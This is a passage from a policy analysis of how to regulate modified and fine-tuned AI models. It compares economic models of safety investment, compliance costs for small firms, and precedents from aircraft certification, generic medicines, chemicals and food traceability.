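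These assumptions fit a company selling API access better than one publishing free weights. The model also treats safety as a single number that either company can increase. In practice, a modifier cannot always fix a weakness in the base model, and the regulator cannot always tell whether the modifier has fixed it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion using a newer model, in which one base developer sells to several competing firms. The developer invests in safety before negotiating access fees, and the firms then add their own safety training. The firms bear the losses from accidents, such as damage to their reputation, and more safety data makes accidents less likely. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for either the developer or the firms increases investment in safety rather than reducing it. Tsoy attributes the difference to the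 earlier model, which treats costs more simply and does not directly model competition or bargaining.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the base developer may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Strict standards could reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the base developer out of the market. His analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

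Both models are theoretical, and their predictions depend on their assumptions about costs, but in both, a minimum standard for base developers can raise safety. A lawmaker who wants to regulate modifiers can make the rule less likely to backfire by setting a standard for base developers at the same time, or by setting the modifiers' standard above what companies already achieve.

### Costs for small firms

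Much of the cost of testing and documentation is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. In an invented example, a firm spends three days on a consequence scan and a change record, eight days writing test cases, and four days running the tests and checking the answers. At €600 a day, the 15 days cost €9,000, which is 1.8% of annual revenue for a firm earning €500,000 and 0.018% for one earning €50 million.

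Frequent updates would raise the cost. If the small firm released a new version every month and each repeat took five days because it could reuse its test cases, the work would take 70 days a year and cost €42,000, or 8.4% of its revenue. This estimate excludes legal advice and the cost of fixing any problems the tests reveal. Automating the tests would save the firm more than simplifying the paperwork could.

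Hacker and Holweg accept that full federated compliance could be prohibitive for small firms, so they propose a lighter route for those that mainly customise existing models. These firms would focus on consequence scanning, follow established codes of conduct and use templates to document their changes. They would remain liable for harm on the same terms as larger companies.

In the example, the lighter route might take only the first three days and cost €1,800. Templates are the most convincing part of this route, since they save time and make records easier to compare. Codes of conduct can also help a firm show a court that it took reasonable care, but only if the codes suit small firms. Hacker and Holweg warn that large technology companies are overrepresented in drafting the technical standards for the AI Act, which may make those standards less useful to small firms.

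The main weakness is testing, because a paper review can miss the damage that harmless-looking data does to a model's refusals. If someone sued, the firm might also lack the before-and-after test results to show that its change had not caused the harm. Keeping liability unchanged is fair to injured people, but it does not give a small firm the means to find a hidden fault.

If the base developer or a public body wrote standard safety tests once for every modifier to use, the tests would catch some of this damage at little cost to each firm. Access to the lighter route should depend on the product as well as the firm's size, because a ten-person company can run a medical chatbot with a million users.

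### Aircraft modifications as a precedent

Aviation regulators already oversee safety-critical products that companies other than the original manufacturer modify. Williams and colleagues describe how the United States and the EU require an aircraft design to have a type certificate, which shows that it meets safety rules, before commercial use. Anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental type certificate. A company that develops winglets, upturned wing tips that save fuel, for existing planes would need one.

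The certificate covers both the winglets and their effect on the original design, so the company has to test and document how the winglets affect the aircraft's performance and safety. Aviation authorities treat a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on features such as weight, balance, structural strength or reliability. An extensive redesign may need a new type certificate.

| | Modified aircraft | Fine-tuned model in the EU |
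|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the original | The manufacturer had to show that the design met safety rules | The base developer documents the model but usually needs no approval |
| Evidence about the change | The modifier tests and documents it | A modifier below the compute threshold usually has no such duty for the model |
| Evidence about the combination | The modifier must show that the changed aircraft is airworthy | Usually no specific duty, unless the product is high-risk |
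| Who answers to the regulator | The manufacturer for the original design, the modifier for the change and its effects | Depends on compute, the product's use and who counts as its provider |

The certificates divide responsibility to the regulator between the manufacturer and the modifier. They do not by themselves decide who must compensate crash victims, and they do not guarantee the modifier access to all the manufacturer's design files. The modifier needs enough information to prove that its change is compatible, and can get it from the manufacturer or by measuring and testing the aircraft.

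The most useful lesson for AI is that whoever makes a change should test the whole modified product. Lawmakers could require this of companies that modify the most capable models or use modified models for high-risk purposes. The modifier would rely on the base developer's evidence for the original model and add its own evidence for the modified product.

Besides lacking an approved original, AI models differ from aircraft in at least two ways. Engineers can measure a change in an aircraft's weight or balance, but no comparable measurement reliably shows whether a change to a neural network is minor. An aircraft also has a known purpose and operating limits, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

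AI models also differ from aircraft in how many would need review. If one person took ten working days to review each of the roughly 200 new Qwen derivatives that appear each day, a regulator would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers for that model family alone. Excluding quantised copies and hobby projects would reduce that number, but individual approval could still work only for a small group of models. Finally, an authority cannot recall every copy of a downloaded model, whereas it can ground an aircraft.

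### Medicines, chemicals and food

The rules for generic medicines suggest a way to reuse earlier safety evidence. A generic manufacturer must show that its product is equivalent to the original. In the United States, this includes showing that it has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. A modifier could similarly show that its model meets the original's safety benchmarks. This would be weaker evidence than that required for generic medicines, because two models with the same score can fail on different questions.

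EU rules on explosives precursors require suppliers to verify that buyers of certain chemicals have a legitimate purpose, and to report suspicious transactions. Companies selling API access to a model can vet customers similarly, but vetting does little once the model's weights are public.

EU food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and which business received it. A similar rule for AI would help investigators trace a fault through a chain of modifiers. However, someone who publishes weights can identify the model they started with but not everyone who downloads the result, so only the requirement to identify the supplier would work reliably.

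### Comparing the four designs

The table compares the four designs on five practical tests. A law can combine designs, for instance by regulating base developers for the dangers that all versions of a model share and modifiers for the dangers of a particular use.

| Test | Base developer | Modifier | Joint duties | Liability and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the knowledge? | It knows how it built the model, but not every later use | It knows its own data and use, but often little about the original | The two have most of it between them, if they share it | The companies have it; the injured person usually does not |
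| Who has access? | It can test the original, and modified versions on its own servers | It can test its own version, and the original while that remains available | They can compare both versions if they cooperate | Depends on what the companies kept and what a court can make them disclose |
| Cost | Low for shared faults, high for faults specific to one use | Repeated in each firm and heaviest for small ones | Less duplicated testing, but more coordination | Low before harm occurs, potentially high afterwards |
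| Enforceability | Good: few, identifiable companies | Difficult: many firms of very different kinds | Good if each task has one owner; otherwise each can blame the other | Depends on someone suing and the defendant being able to pay |
| Open weights and malicious modifiers | Mostly limited to measures before release | Gives regulators power to act, if they can find the modifier | Weak, because malicious modifiers will not cooperate | Weak against modifiers who are anonymous or have no money |
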